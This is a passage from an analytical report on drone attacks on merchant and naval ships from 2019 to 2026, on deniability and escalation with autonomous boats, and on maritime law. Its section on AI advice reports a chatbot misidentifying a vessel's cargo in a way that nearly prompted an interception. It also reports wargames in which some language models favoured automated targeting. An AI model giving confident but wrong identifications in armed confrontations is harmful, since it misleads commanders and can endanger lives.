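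If the American account is right, the attackers hit merchant ships anonymously without using uncrewed craft. But they had to get close enough to touch the hull, and the best evidence against them came from a boat crew that returned to retrieve an unexploded mine. An exploding drone can hit a ship without anyone going near it before or after the attack.

### The Mercer Street, 2021

The Mercer Street was a Liberian-flagged tanker with a Japanese owner and an Israeli-controlled manager in London. Israel and Iran had each been attacking ships linked to the other for months. On 29 July 2021, two explosive drones missed the tanker off Oman and fell into the sea. A third hit the bridge the next day, blew a hole nearly two metres across and killed the Romanian captain and a British security guard.

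American explosives specialists boarded the tanker and recovered part of a wing and some internal components that were nearly identical to parts from known Iranian attack drones. They also found traces of military explosive, and the US military noted that the tanker had been within range of drones launched from Iran. This was better evidence of who made the drone than of who operated it, since Iran also gives drones to allied groups. The G7 foreign ministers nevertheless concluded that Iran was responsible.

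Iran denied responsibility for the attack, but Al-Alam, an Iranian state television channel in Arabic, had already quoted unnamed sources who called the attack a reply to an Israeli strike in Syria. A government can use such reports to let its enemy know the reason for an attack while officially denying responsibility.

Britain and Romania summoned Iran's ambassadors and, with Liberia, wrote to the Security Council. The United States promised a collective response and in October sanctioned the head of the IRGC's drone command, which it held responsible. No government publicly acknowledged using force.

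In November 2022 a drone hit the Pacific Zircon, another Liberian-flagged tanker with an Israeli connection, also off Oman. Nobody was hurt. The United States again examined the debris and blamed Iran, but governments did not summon ambassadors or issue joint statements on the scale they had after the Mercer Street attack. The two attacks were alike in weapon, location and suspect, so the deaths on the Mercer Street probably explain much of the difference. Even that attack led to no known military reprisal.

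### How sea drones became a proven weapon

Ukraine and the Houthis showed other armed forces that explosive boats could damage ships. Ukraine used several to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol in October 2022, and in August 2023 one of its boats blew a hole in the Russian tanker SIG near the Kerch Strait.

Between November 2023 and the end of 2024, the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea. They mostly used missiles and aerial drones, but in June 2024 an explosive drone boat hit the stern of the Tutor, a bulk carrier. One sailor died, and the ship sank several days later. Russia, which had suffered most from Ukraine's drone boats, copied them. In August 2025 it announced that one of its own drone boats had sunk the Ukrainian naval ship Simferopol.

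Remote operators usually steer these boats by video, and Ukraine and the Houthis have both claimed many of their attacks. The boats succeeded mainly because they were cheap and had no crew, and much less because of software control or deniability.

### Attacks on Russia's trade outside the Black Sea

In early 2025 explosions damaged several tankers that had called at Russian ports, including the Seajewel off the Italian port of Savona. Investigators suspected limpet mines, and nobody took responsibility. That December an unnamed official of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told journalists that the agency's aerial drones had hit the tanker Qendil in the Mediterranean, more than 2,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A briefing like this lets an agency take credit for an attack without making a formal statement that foreign governments would have to answer.

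The attacks in the Mediterranean continued in 2026. In March drones hit the Arctic Metagaz, a Russian gas tanker, about 150 nautical miles from Malta, according to Illum's *Il-UN titlob investigazzjoni wara attakki bid-drones fuq żewġ bastimenti qrib il-Libja*. The damaged ship drifted north, and Malta drew up contingency plans. In September aerial drones dropped munitions on the Lady Mariia, a Russian cargo ship under American and Ukrainian sanctions. The Insider's *Sanctioned Russian ship Lady Mariia, tied to arms shipments, attacked by drones* (2026) reported that the head of a Ukrainian research institute published footage of the attack. Publishing the footage suggests a Ukrainian connection but isn't a claim of responsibility.

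On 11 November 2026 the Russian cargo ship Baltic Leader sent a distress message reporting an "act of piracy/armed attack in progress", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baltic Leader, sanctioned Russian ship, presumed sunk off Egypt after attack*. It then fell silent about 180 kilometres north of the Egyptian coast. A passing bulk carrier rescued 15 of the crew, but this became public only 19 days later, through one of the carrier's insurers. Security and shipping sources quoted in MarineLink's *Russian Cargo Ship Presumed Sunk Off Egypt, 15 Crew Members Rescued* (2026) thought small craft and drones had probably attacked the Baltic Leader. Neither Russia's defence ministry nor Ukraine's presidency immediately replied to questions. Zoria (2026), in *Russian cargo ship whose owner is sanctioned for arms runs likely sank*, noted that nobody had claimed the attack.

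Ukraine is the obvious suspect. Because it is already at war with Russia, leaving an attack unclaimed would help it less with Russia than with countries such as Egypt, which would then have no official statement to protest against.

### Benghazi, before and after the claim

The attacks at Benghazi on 22 November 2026 stayed anonymous for about a day. Early that day, an explosion sank the Merkury, a Russian corvette that had stopped in the eastern Libyan port for fuel and supplies. That evening, explosive boats hit a cargo ship off the coast and injured some of its crew.

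The first official accounts contained serious mistakes. Investigators in eastern Libya initially blamed aerial drones for the attack on the corvette, according to Xinhua's *2nd vessel targeted by explosive-laden unmanned boats off Libya's Benghazi coast* (2026), but Ukraine later released video of sea drones hitting it. Libyan military sources said the cargo ship flew the Maltese flag. Illum reported that Malta's interior minister, Glenn Bedingfield, disputed this and said the ship was probably the Russian-registered Ascalon. If he is right, early reports made an attack on Russian shipping look like an attack on a member of the European Union.

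Even the number of boats is uncertain. A Libyan television channel reported that local forces had destroyed at least 12, while military sources said more than 20. Ukraine said it had used seven against the two ships, according to *Benghazi asked the UN who sank a Russian warship in its port* (Zoria, 2026). Either Ukraine left out the boats that never reached a target, or the Libyans counted too many.

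On Sunday evening, nobody had taken responsibility for the attack on the Russian ship. B.T.'s *20 maritime droner er blevet opsnappet ud for Libyens kyst* (2026) reported that Libya's eastern government condemned the attack and promised legal and diplomatic consequences, but accused no one. The UN mission in Libya asked for an independent inquiry. Kyiv then confirmed that it was responsible.

The internationally recognised government in Tripoli, the eastern government's rival, condemned the Ukrainian operation on the Monday. Musa al-Koni, vice-president of the council that acts as Libya's head of state, called the attack on the warship "a declaration of war against the Libyan state". Al-Koni planned to take the matter to the Security Council and the International Court of Justice, according to *Libya rages at Ukraine over ship strike* (Cook, 2026).

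Libya responded more mildly: by 30 November, Tripoli had recalled its ambassador to Ukraine for consultations (Vivdych, *Libya's internationally recognized government recalls its ambassador to Ukraine for consultations*, 2026). Ukraine's foreign minister had meanwhile assured his Libyan counterpart that Ukraine did not intend to extend the war to Libya, according to Enikos' *Ουκρανία* (2026).

The claim gave Libyan politicians someone to accuse, which probably explains much of their anger. But some of the anger may have been about the deaths of two Libyan naval officers, which the eastern authorities reported. Early reports had mentioned only ten people with light injuries.

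Libya's eastern government said there were indications that the boats had come from western Libya, which its rivals in Tripoli control, according to gCaptain's *Ukraine Insists Attack on Russian Ships in Libya was Self-Defense* (2026). Cook mentions reports that a few Ukrainian special forces soldiers have worked from at least two Libyan sites since late 2025. If the boats did start from Libya, Ukraine extended its reach by sending people abroad rather than by building boats that could cross the Mediterranean. Those people can be photographed or arrested, and their presence draws their hosts into the dispute.

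Finland and Italy also had to respond to attacks that they did not doubt Ukraine had carried out. On 21 November drones set fire to the Russian cargo ship Sparta II in the Gulf of Finland, and the burning ship drifted into Finnish waters. President Zelensky confirmed three days later that Ukraine was responsible. Finland's defence minister said Helsinki had made clear to Kyiv the risks of such attacks near civilian shipping routes, and Italy called the Benghazi operation a "mistake". Both governments presumably held back because they support Ukraine against Russia.

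### Ships hit off Romania and Bulgaria

The strikes near Romania's Sulina canal were closer to the kind of attack that theorists of deniability describe. The canal links the Danube to the Black Sea, and Ukraine exports goods through it. Late on 14 November 2026, drones hit three ships: the Greek-flagged tanker Evia Petrol V, and the Marsol and the Ali Najafov, both registered in Saint Kitts and Nevis. Another drone had hit a fourth ship, reportedly the Larissa 1, the night before. The crews put out the fires on the three ships, and nobody on the four ships was hurt.

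Romanian radar had picked up "aerial targets", so the drones were aircraft. gCaptain's *Three Ships Struck By Drones In Black Sea Near Romanian Shipping Canal* (2026) reports that the defence ministry placed two of the ships inside Romanian territorial waters, 4 and 5 nautical miles from the canal. The Maritime Executive's *Three More Ships Hit by Drone Strikes off Coast of Romania* (2026) places all three in territorial waters.

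Romania scrambled fighter jets twice and asked its allies for surveillance flights and counter-drone equipment. France had already sent a maritime patrol aircraft. Romanian officials called the strikes a consequence of Russia's war but did not say whose drones they were. Russia has denied targeting Ukraine's neighbours.

The Maritime Executive argues that only Russia would benefit from attacking ships there, and points out that in the same week Russia claimed attacks on 15 other ships with links to Ukraine. A motive alone does not prove that Russia was responsible. A drone aimed at a Ukrainian port on the Danube could also stray across the border, but stray drones are unlikely to have hit four ships in two nights. Russia seems to have claimed attacks it could describe as part of its war with Ukraine, while avoiding any link to those in the waters of a NATO member.

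Romania had been more direct before. According to an earlier gCaptain headline, it blamed Russia for a drone that sank a cargo ship, killing one person and leaving three missing. The loss of life may have made silence harder to defend, or investigators may have had better evidence.

In a similar attack in October, three drones hit the Chelsea 3, a Maltese-flagged cargo ship, off Bulgaria's coast. Rescuers saved all 15 crew members, five of them with light injuries, and another ship hit in the same area sank, according to Illum's *Bastiment bil-bandiera Maltija jintlaqat minn tliet drones fil-Baħar l-Iswed* (2026). A company in Odesa managed the Chelsea 3, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drones strike Malta-flagged ship off the coast of Bulgaria; Ukraine’s FM responds* (2026). One side in a war can therefore treat a ship as part of the enemy's trade even if it flies a neutral country's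 flag.

### A tanker off Oman

On 11 October 2026, a drone hit the Petro Dolphin, a small tanker waiting to berth at Sohar in Oman, and two Indian sailors went missing. The Maritime Executive's *Two Seafarers Missing in Drone Attack on Product Tanker off Oman* (2026) called it a suspected Iranian strike, far from the main fighting around the Strait of Hormuz. The location is odd for an Iranian strike because Oman was neutral and had recently agreed with Iran on how to share control of the strait.

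India identified the ship and reported on the search for its citizens. The ship's owner was in the Emirates, and the ship seems to have been falsely flying Nicaragua's flag. If so, it had no genuine flag state to protest on its behalf. It had not appeared on commercial tracking services since May. Reports of two other attacks that weekend, at the eastern end of the strait and north of Oman's Musandam peninsula, described the weapons only as "projectiles", which could mean drones, missiles or shells.

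### In the war or outside it

The states involved in these attacks were at war to different degrees. Ukraine can present a strike on a Russian naval ship as part of an open war, and Russia can do the same when it hits a ship carrying arms to Odesa. The location of an attack can still involve a country that is not fighting, as it did at Benghazi and in the Gulf of Finland.

Other attacks in the war zone hit ships from countries outside the war. In July two drones damaged the Nordic Zenith, which ExxonMobil had chartered to load oil off Russia's Black Sea coast. The terminal's operator named no culprit, according to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Attacked by Drone in the Black Sea* (2026). In October uncrewed boats set fire to the Liberian-flagged tanker Aframax Rio near Sochi. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus-linked tanker ablaze off Sochi after Black Sea drone attack* (2026) reported that rescuers saved all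 23 crew. The owners of both ships had sent them to a Russian coast during a naval war, so other governments could treat the damage as a commercial risk.

The Evia Petrol V had the strongest claim to be outside the war. It was a Greek-flagged ship in Romanian waters, and both countries are NATO members that are not at war with Russia. If drones make states more willing to attack outsiders anonymously, such attacks should become more common. The attacks off Oman and Bulgaria are similar, but all three happened near an active war, so they are weak evidence of how a state at peace, such as China, would use drones against Philippine shipping.

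### Doubt, few deaths or unwillingness to fight

The Houthi campaign is the most useful comparison because it drew a forceful response. The United States and Britain began bombing Houthi targets in January 2024, nearly two months before a Houthi attack first killed merchant sailors.

| Attack | How certain was the culprit? | People killed or missing | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Oman, June 2019 | Disputed | None | Troops and naval patrols |
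| Mercer Street, 2021 | Fairly certain | 2 | Protests, then sanctions |
| Pacific Zircon, 2022 | Fairly certain | None | Public blame |
| Houthi attacks up to January 2024 | Certain, the Houthis claimed them | No merchant sailors | Air strikes |
| Petro Dolphin, October 2026 | Iran suspected | 2 | Search and rescue |
| Sulina, November 2026 | Russia strongly suspected | None | Jets and requests for allied help |
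| Benghazi, November 2026 | Certain after a day | 2 Libyan officers reported dead | Ambassador recalled, legal action threatened |

A lack of deaths can't be the main reason for mild responses. Two people died on the Mercer Street and no state acknowledged retaliating, while the Houthis faced air strikes before they had killed any merchant sailors. By then the Houthis had fired at American warships and disrupted one of the world's main trade routes, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of what was at stake.

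Doubt about who was responsible accounts for more, but mainly for what governments say. Libyan officials used much stronger language once Ukraine admitted responsibility. In 2019 the disagreement over the video gave Germany and Japan a reason not to endorse American accusations. Doubt doesn't explain why Britain and the United States held back after the Mercer Street attack, when they had publicly said they knew who was responsible. Nor does it explain why Libya limited itself to diplomacy after Ukraine claimed the Benghazi attack.

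Governments' unwillingness to fight fits the cases best, but this explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is that they didn't fight. The suspect's strength is a fairer test, because observers can judge it before the response. Russia has nuclear weapons, and Iran could have closed the Strait of Hormuz. The Houthis could do far less damage to Britain or the United States in return. Libya had no practical way to attack Ukraine. The one clearly military response was against the weakest suspect by this measure.

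But seven cases that differ in many ways can't prove the point. The Houthis also attacked repeatedly, and the strikes against them began after almost two months of attacks, a joint warning and a large attack that Western warships had to repel. A single unclaimed strike gives a government less reason to act, however weak the attacker. It can also be less clear which government should respond to an attack on a merchant ship than when a coast guard loses one of its own ships. The Mercer Street had ties to Liberia, Japan, Britain, Israel and Romania, and each could reasonably look to another to lead the response.

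A reputation for being dangerous may therefore protect a coercer better than a stealthy drone does, and deniability may mostly give the target an excuse not to fight.

### More attacks, over a wider area

Attacks on merchant ships have become much more frequent. Attacks in May and June 2019 damaged six ships. The Houthis attacked about two ships a week during their campaign of 2023 and 2024. In July 2026 the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said they had hit 20 Russian vessels, 17 of them tankers, in a single night, and in November Russia claimed to have hit 15 vessels in a week. The Ukrainian and Russian figures come from the attackers, who want to look effective, but even half those numbers would be well above the Houthis' average.

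The attacks have also spread. Until the end of 2024 they clustered around the Gulf, the Red Sea and the Black Sea. By the end of 2026 they had reached the Gulf of Finland and several parts of the Mediterranean. But the limpet mine attacks of 2025 had already reached Italy without drones, and the Benghazi boats may have started from a nearby shore, so the spread does not simply reflect better technology.

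It is less clear that each attack has become deadlier. Reports say what happened to the crews of twelve of the merchant ships described in this section as hit in 2026, and three of those ships had people killed or missing. Two people died on the Royad Mammadov off Romania in the autumn, the cargo ship for which Romania blamed Russia had one dead and three missing, and the Petro Dolphin had two missing. The other nine had no reported deaths. These ships are not a fair sample because they were drawn from news coverage, and reporters are more likely to cover attacks that kill. Total deaths could rise simply because there are more attacks, even if most crews survive.

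Any count will also miss some attacks. The two drones that missed the Mercer Street became known largely because a third hit it, so other failed attacks probably go unrecorded. Some attacks are recorded only as a projectile strike or a fire of unknown cause. Attacks on ships carrying sanctioned cargo are especially hard to count, since many of these ships switch off their tracking signals and some fly false flags. Their owners may prefer to leave a loss unreported rather than explain where the ship was going.

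## What changes when software, and not a remote operator, decides?

Remote operators steered most of the explosive boats that have hit ships since 2022, so those attacks are poor evidence about software control. A person who steers a boat into another ship's path does so either deliberately or by mistake, but a boat steered by software may do something that nobody chose, and even its owner may not know why.

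### What current craft can do alone

The word "drone" doesn't indicate how autonomous a craft is, because journalists use it for almost any uncrewed craft, whether a pilot steers it by video or it crosses an ocean alone. Following a planned route autonomously is now routine. In 2021 the Nomad, one of the US Navy's Overlord test ships, travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the American Gulf coast to California, 98 per cent of it in autonomous mode, according to the Pentagon.

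Avoiding other vessels is harder. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two drone boats had collided during a US Navy test off California. One had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, the other ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. In a test a few weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. The autonomy that the US Navy demands of its medium USV is so far a requirement for prototypes, which is little evidence of how well they will perform.

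Software can also keep a craft at a set distance from a ship that radar or a camera has found, but a person usually still has to judge what the ship's crew intends. A cutter that slows down, for example, may be giving way or preparing to lower a boarding party.

Some weapons have selected their own targets for decades. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) gives two American examples. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, can find and fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. The CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule, waits underwater until it detects the sound of an enemy ship. Both are designed to find a narrow class of targets that few harmless objects resemble. Picking out a hostile boat among the fishing fleets at a disputed reef would be much harder.

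Policy also limits what software may attack. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Under the same directive, a weapon on an uncrewed craft that normally relies on a person to select its targets must not start selecting them itself if contact is lost. China's position is less clear. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) notes that Beijing called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons in 2016 and a year later published the AI plan on which its own development of them is based.

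These rules cover weapons, but most grey-zone coercion consists of following, crowding and blocking. A navy could require a person to approve every shot and still let software decide how close to pass to another country's cutter.

### A turn across the bow

Suppose an autonomous boat, with its owner's flag on the hull, has been shadowing a coast guard cutter for several hours. Its radio link drops, and it turns across the cutter's bow 250 metres ahead. At 15 knots the cutter will cover that distance in about 32 seconds. The captain can turn, stop or open fire in that time, but can't find out why the boat turned. The reason matters mainly for what the two governments do afterwards.

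| Explanation | What the cutter might observe | What the owner might find | Response it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: an operator commanded the turn or planned it in advance | Radio traffic just before the turn; the boat cuts in again when the cutter changes course | The command, or the mission file | Protest, penalties and readiness to disable the next boat |
| Software rule: the boat heads home when it loses its link, and home lies beyond the cutter | A straight course towards a known base | The rule, with a date before the voyage | A demand for a different rule or a wider distance |
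| Sensor error: the boat failed to register the cutter | No reaction to anything the cutter does; glare, spray or rain | Camera and radar recordings | Acceptance of the mistake, if the owner keeps similar boats in port until it fixes them |
| Jamming: somebody blocked the link or satellite navigation | Trouble with its own receivers, unless it was doing the jamming | A burst of radio noise, or a sudden jump in recorded position | A search for the jammer, or an end to jamming at close range |
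| Hacking: an outsider sent false commands | Probably nothing unusual | Commands that no operator sent, unless the intruder erased them | Restraint on both sides while they look for the intruder |

The cutter's crew may be unable to tell from the bridge whether a remote operator ordered the boat's manoeuvre or a software rule triggered it. If the cutter jammed the link and the boat then followed its rule to return home, both sides helped cause the near miss, and each has a motive to mention only the other's part.

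*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation that apply here. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, perhaps because a machine malfunctioned. In inadvertent escalation, a state does what it intended without realising that this crosses the other side's red line. If a boat comes too close to a cutter because its sensors missed it, the escalation is accidental. If the boat's owner thinks 50 metres is a respectful distance but the cutter's captain regards it as an attack, the escalation is inadvertent, and repairing the boat would not prevent it.

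Software on both sides could make matters worse. Leys compares the risk to that of stock-trading programs, which some blame for setting off crashes by reacting to each other's sales faster than people could follow. In one of Leys's imagined crises, an American drone rams a Chinese one that has come too close to a crewed fighter, and both countries respond by sending more drones. Leys expects autonomous patrols to make such crises more likely but less dangerous. The argument rests on analogy, as no known confrontation at sea has followed that course.

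### "Ours, but we did not mean it"

A state caught sending a craft can say it belongs to someone else. If the craft is autonomous, the state has a second kind of deniability, because it can admit owning the craft but blame a malfunction. In terms of the decision rule for coercers, the target knows who is responsible (p is high), but the excuse may make the target less likely to respond (r falls).

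When software decides, the owner of a flagged boat can make its demand clear and later disown a manoeuvre that went too far. This could suit a coercer better than anonymity, which leaves the target unsure whose demands to obey.

The target may also welcome the excuse, because, as Leys argues, there is no one to retaliate against if no one is to blame. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet, and Moscow says its autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, which nobody can check. The United States does not want to fight Russia over the incident, so it can cite the possible accident and propose inspections.

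Crewed forces already use this excuse, as Russia did after one of its fighters released a missile near a British aircraft in 2022. Removing the pilot removes a witness who might contradict the official account. But people may still hold a government responsible when a machine was in control. Leys cites a study which found that people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for bad outcomes when the weapons were autonomous. The study measured blame, however, and people can blame a government without wanting to retaliate against it.

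If the owner blames a lost link for the boat's turn, the target can check the boat's logs, which should show when the link failed, what the sensors detected and which instruction moved the rudder. But the owner holds the logs and could alter them, or refuse to share genuine ones because they reveal how its boats work. If the boat sinks, there may be no logs. The target's cutter has its own radar track and radio recordings, and if these show that the boat was still exchanging signals with its operator as it turned, they contradict the owner's account.

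Repeated incidents are more revealing than a single one. Suppose a boat spends 5 per cent of its time at sea near foreign ships. If faults occur at random, the chance that three in a row happen near a foreign ship is one in 8,000 (0.05³). Real faults are less random, because collision-avoidance software has little to do on an empty sea. Its defects will naturally appear near other ships, and every boat running the same program may have the same defect. The target also won't hear about faults that happen when nobody is around. Three similar incidents therefore don't prove that anyone ordered them, but they make it very hard for the owner to claim it didn't know about the problem.

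The owner's actions after an incident are easier to observe than its intentions. A government embarrassed by a real malfunction can keep similar boats in port, order them to stay further away, or pay for the damage. If it keeps sending them unchanged, it has chosen to risk another near miss, and the target can reasonably treat the next one as deliberate, whatever the logs contain.

This test works less well underwater. In Leys's final scenario, American submersibles that have lost contact with their commanders don't receive word of a ceasefire, and one sinks a Chinese cruiser during the peace talks. Washington has to admit that it can't call the rest off. It could still stop launching more and warn ships away from the patrol area. It also chose to send out armed craft that it might be unable to recall, which weakens any claim that the sinking was simply bad luck.

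### Two games with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes an early wargame of a crisis in which both sides rely on autonomous systems. The players represented China on one side and the United States and its allies, chiefly Japan, on the other, in a future East Asia where all of them had large numbers of such systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published a move-by-move account of the game.

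China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but this had little effect. China only watched when Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous.

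China next followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent submarine hunters, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a large missile attack that killed people and damaged the allied fleet. The fleet withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

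RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves supports at least as well the explanation that the allies' restraint over uncrewed losses ran out. China attacked uncrewed targets, perhaps expecting a mild response because nobody would die. After several losses, the allies chose to respond by killing a crew, and nothing in the account suggests that a machine rushed them into it. The game is therefore weaker evidence about speed than about restraint, especially as the systems were imaginary and somebody had to guess how they would behave.

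RAND found that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but that an ally might not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. These findings are compatible because an ally and an enemy can interpret the same deployment differently. RAND also judged that the safest mix was people making the decisions with machines at the front, and that the reverse was the most dangerous. The allies were closer to the safest mix, but this left China to decide when to escalate.

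Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. Sacks develops the idea with a blockade of uncrewed ships that will attack anything that comes within a set distance. The blockade can act as a reliable tripwire only if the software does what its owner says it will and the other side knows this. If the software is unreliable but the other side believes in it, the tripwire is a bluff. The more a coercer insists that its boats always follow their programmed limits, the less believably it can blame a malfunction when one of them crosses another ship's bow.

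*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game built around a malfunction. The researchers divided 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government experience into 48 teams, each advising the American president. A US carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. By the next move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

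In this game, China's posture had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The estimated chance of an aggressive action after the accident was 94 per cent for teams that had acted aggressively beforehand and 65 per cent for those that had tried to calm things down.

All 48 teams advised the owner of the weapon, so the game can't show whether China would have accepted that the deaths were an accident. To test that, researchers would need teams advising the side that was attacked, with some told that a person had ordered the attack and others that software had malfunctioned. Other games with uncrewed forces mostly test how well those forces fight. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) examined long-range underwater vehicles around Taiwan and found them useful but not decisive. *An Experiment in Tactical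 Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) included both remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, but in land battles that had already begun.

### When the software only gives advice

Software can also affect a confrontation by advising people. On the cutter's bridge, a program might label the approaching boat an attacker and leave the captain to decide whether to fire. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because a machine produced it.

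Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task three years earlier. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

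In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets 3.9 per cent. The AI was right in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Across all the rounds, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was supposedly well tested, and it made little difference whether that source was an AI or a person.

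Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because if only half the rounds had correct advice, people would have had to reject nine in ten correct recommendations. It seems to count everybody who kept their first answer, including those who were already right. The result on automation bias is sounder, but it comes from students looking at pictures, and a tired officer with a boat 30 seconds away might do worse.

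Both mistakes have real counterparts. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Software can create that danger even when no uncrewed craft is involved. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

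### Could software be more careful than a crew?

The Vincennes case also supports giving software more control. A program does not panic or lose its temper, and its owner can instruct it to keep half a mile from other ships and stop whenever its sensor readings conflict. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and think it could give leaders more time in a crisis. They also warn that programs built on fixed rules often do badly in situations their designers didn't foresee, and an opponent at a disputed reef would have good reason to create such situations.

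The captains of the two Chinese ships that collided near Scarborough Shoal in August 2025 were deliberately taking risks to stop a Philippine ship. Good collision-avoidance software might have prevented the accident, but a government that wants its captains to take such risks could program software to take them too.

An opponent can also exploit cautious software. If a boat always stops when another vessel comes within 100 metres, a militia trawler can hold it in place all day. The owner would then be tempted to make the software less cautious or less predictable, and either change would make accidents more likely.

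The experimental evidence for cautious software comes mostly from language models. Lamparth and colleagues gave their scenario to three OpenAI models, which were more inclined than the human teams to hold fire unless fired upon. Two of the three were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting. Describing the simulated players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so telling a model to be careful may have less effect than expected.

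The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a committee of people with one simulated by GPT-4. Each handled a crisis in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block its rescue. The AI committee was more cautious, but in its game the people playing China went on to invade. Each committee played only once, so this could be chance, but restraint by one side does not guarantee peace. War on the Rocks described a game in September 2026 whose AI players also avoided war at first, and called for controlled experiments to replace such anecdotes. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response unless outsiders can audit the case for its safety.

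Patrol boats will not necessarily be steered by language models. In a German project that simulated 5,000 fights between uncrewed fleets, tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents, according to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026). A chatbot's caution in a simulated committee is therefore weak evidence of how a boat's navigation software would behave 250 metres from a cutter.

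Real incidents give more support to the argument that uncrewed craft keep better records. An uncrewed boat can store its position, speed and several camera views for every encounter, whereas a captain's report depends on memory and loyalty. The Reaper's video of the 2023 collision over the Black Sea is one example, but the Pentagon released it because it helped the American case. If the recordings would show that the owner ordered the turn, the owner can keep them secret or claim that the recorder failed along with the steering.

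## Which legal rules apply to uncrewed craft, and what do they leave open?

A recording can show what an uncrewed boat did, but whether its target was entitled to seize it, sink it or demand compensation is a legal question. The answer depends largely on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a 1982 treaty whose drafters assumed that ships had people on board. The United States never joined the treaty, but it accepts most of the rules as customary law, which is binding law formed by what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation.

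### Ship, warship or weapon?

UNCLOS gives ships rights of navigation without defining a ship, but Article 29 defines a warship. It must belong to a state's armed forces and carry marks showing its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and its crew must be under military discipline. An uncrewed boat can carry the marks, and an officer ashore can arguably command it, so the dispute over whether it can be a warship is mostly about the crew requirement.

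Article 94 raises a similar problem for ordinary ships. It requires the flag state to put each ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a crew suited to its type and size. RSIS's *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024) takes this to mean that ships must have crews, in which case a drone could not be a ship. But for a boat designed to run with nobody aboard, the right crew size might be zero. In June 2023 a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, decided that a master could work away from the ship if able to intervene when necessary. Raul Pedrozo, a professor at the US Naval War College, described the decision to Hajare in *In Conversation*.

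The United States makes the broadest claim. The US Navy's legal handbook, quoted in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025), treats the navy's uncrewed systems as sovereign property, immune from foreign jurisdiction "in all cases". It also allows a warship's commander and crew to work remotely. Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar view in 2021, when it told the House of Lords that Article 29 should apply to uncrewed military vessels so that states answer for how they use them. According to Marine Technology News' *Uncrewed Boats Are Changing the Way Wars Are Fought at Sea* (2023), the Lords left the question open.

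China's position is harder to establish, and its conduct is the best guide. When its navy took an American glider in 2016, Beijing called the glider an unidentified object, while Washington called it a "sovereign immune vessel". Chen, a Chinese legal scholar, thinks the uncrewed craft that states use for surveillance are usually not ships. Chen also sets out the argument that a government may call its drone a warship in its own law, but that other governments don't have to agree.

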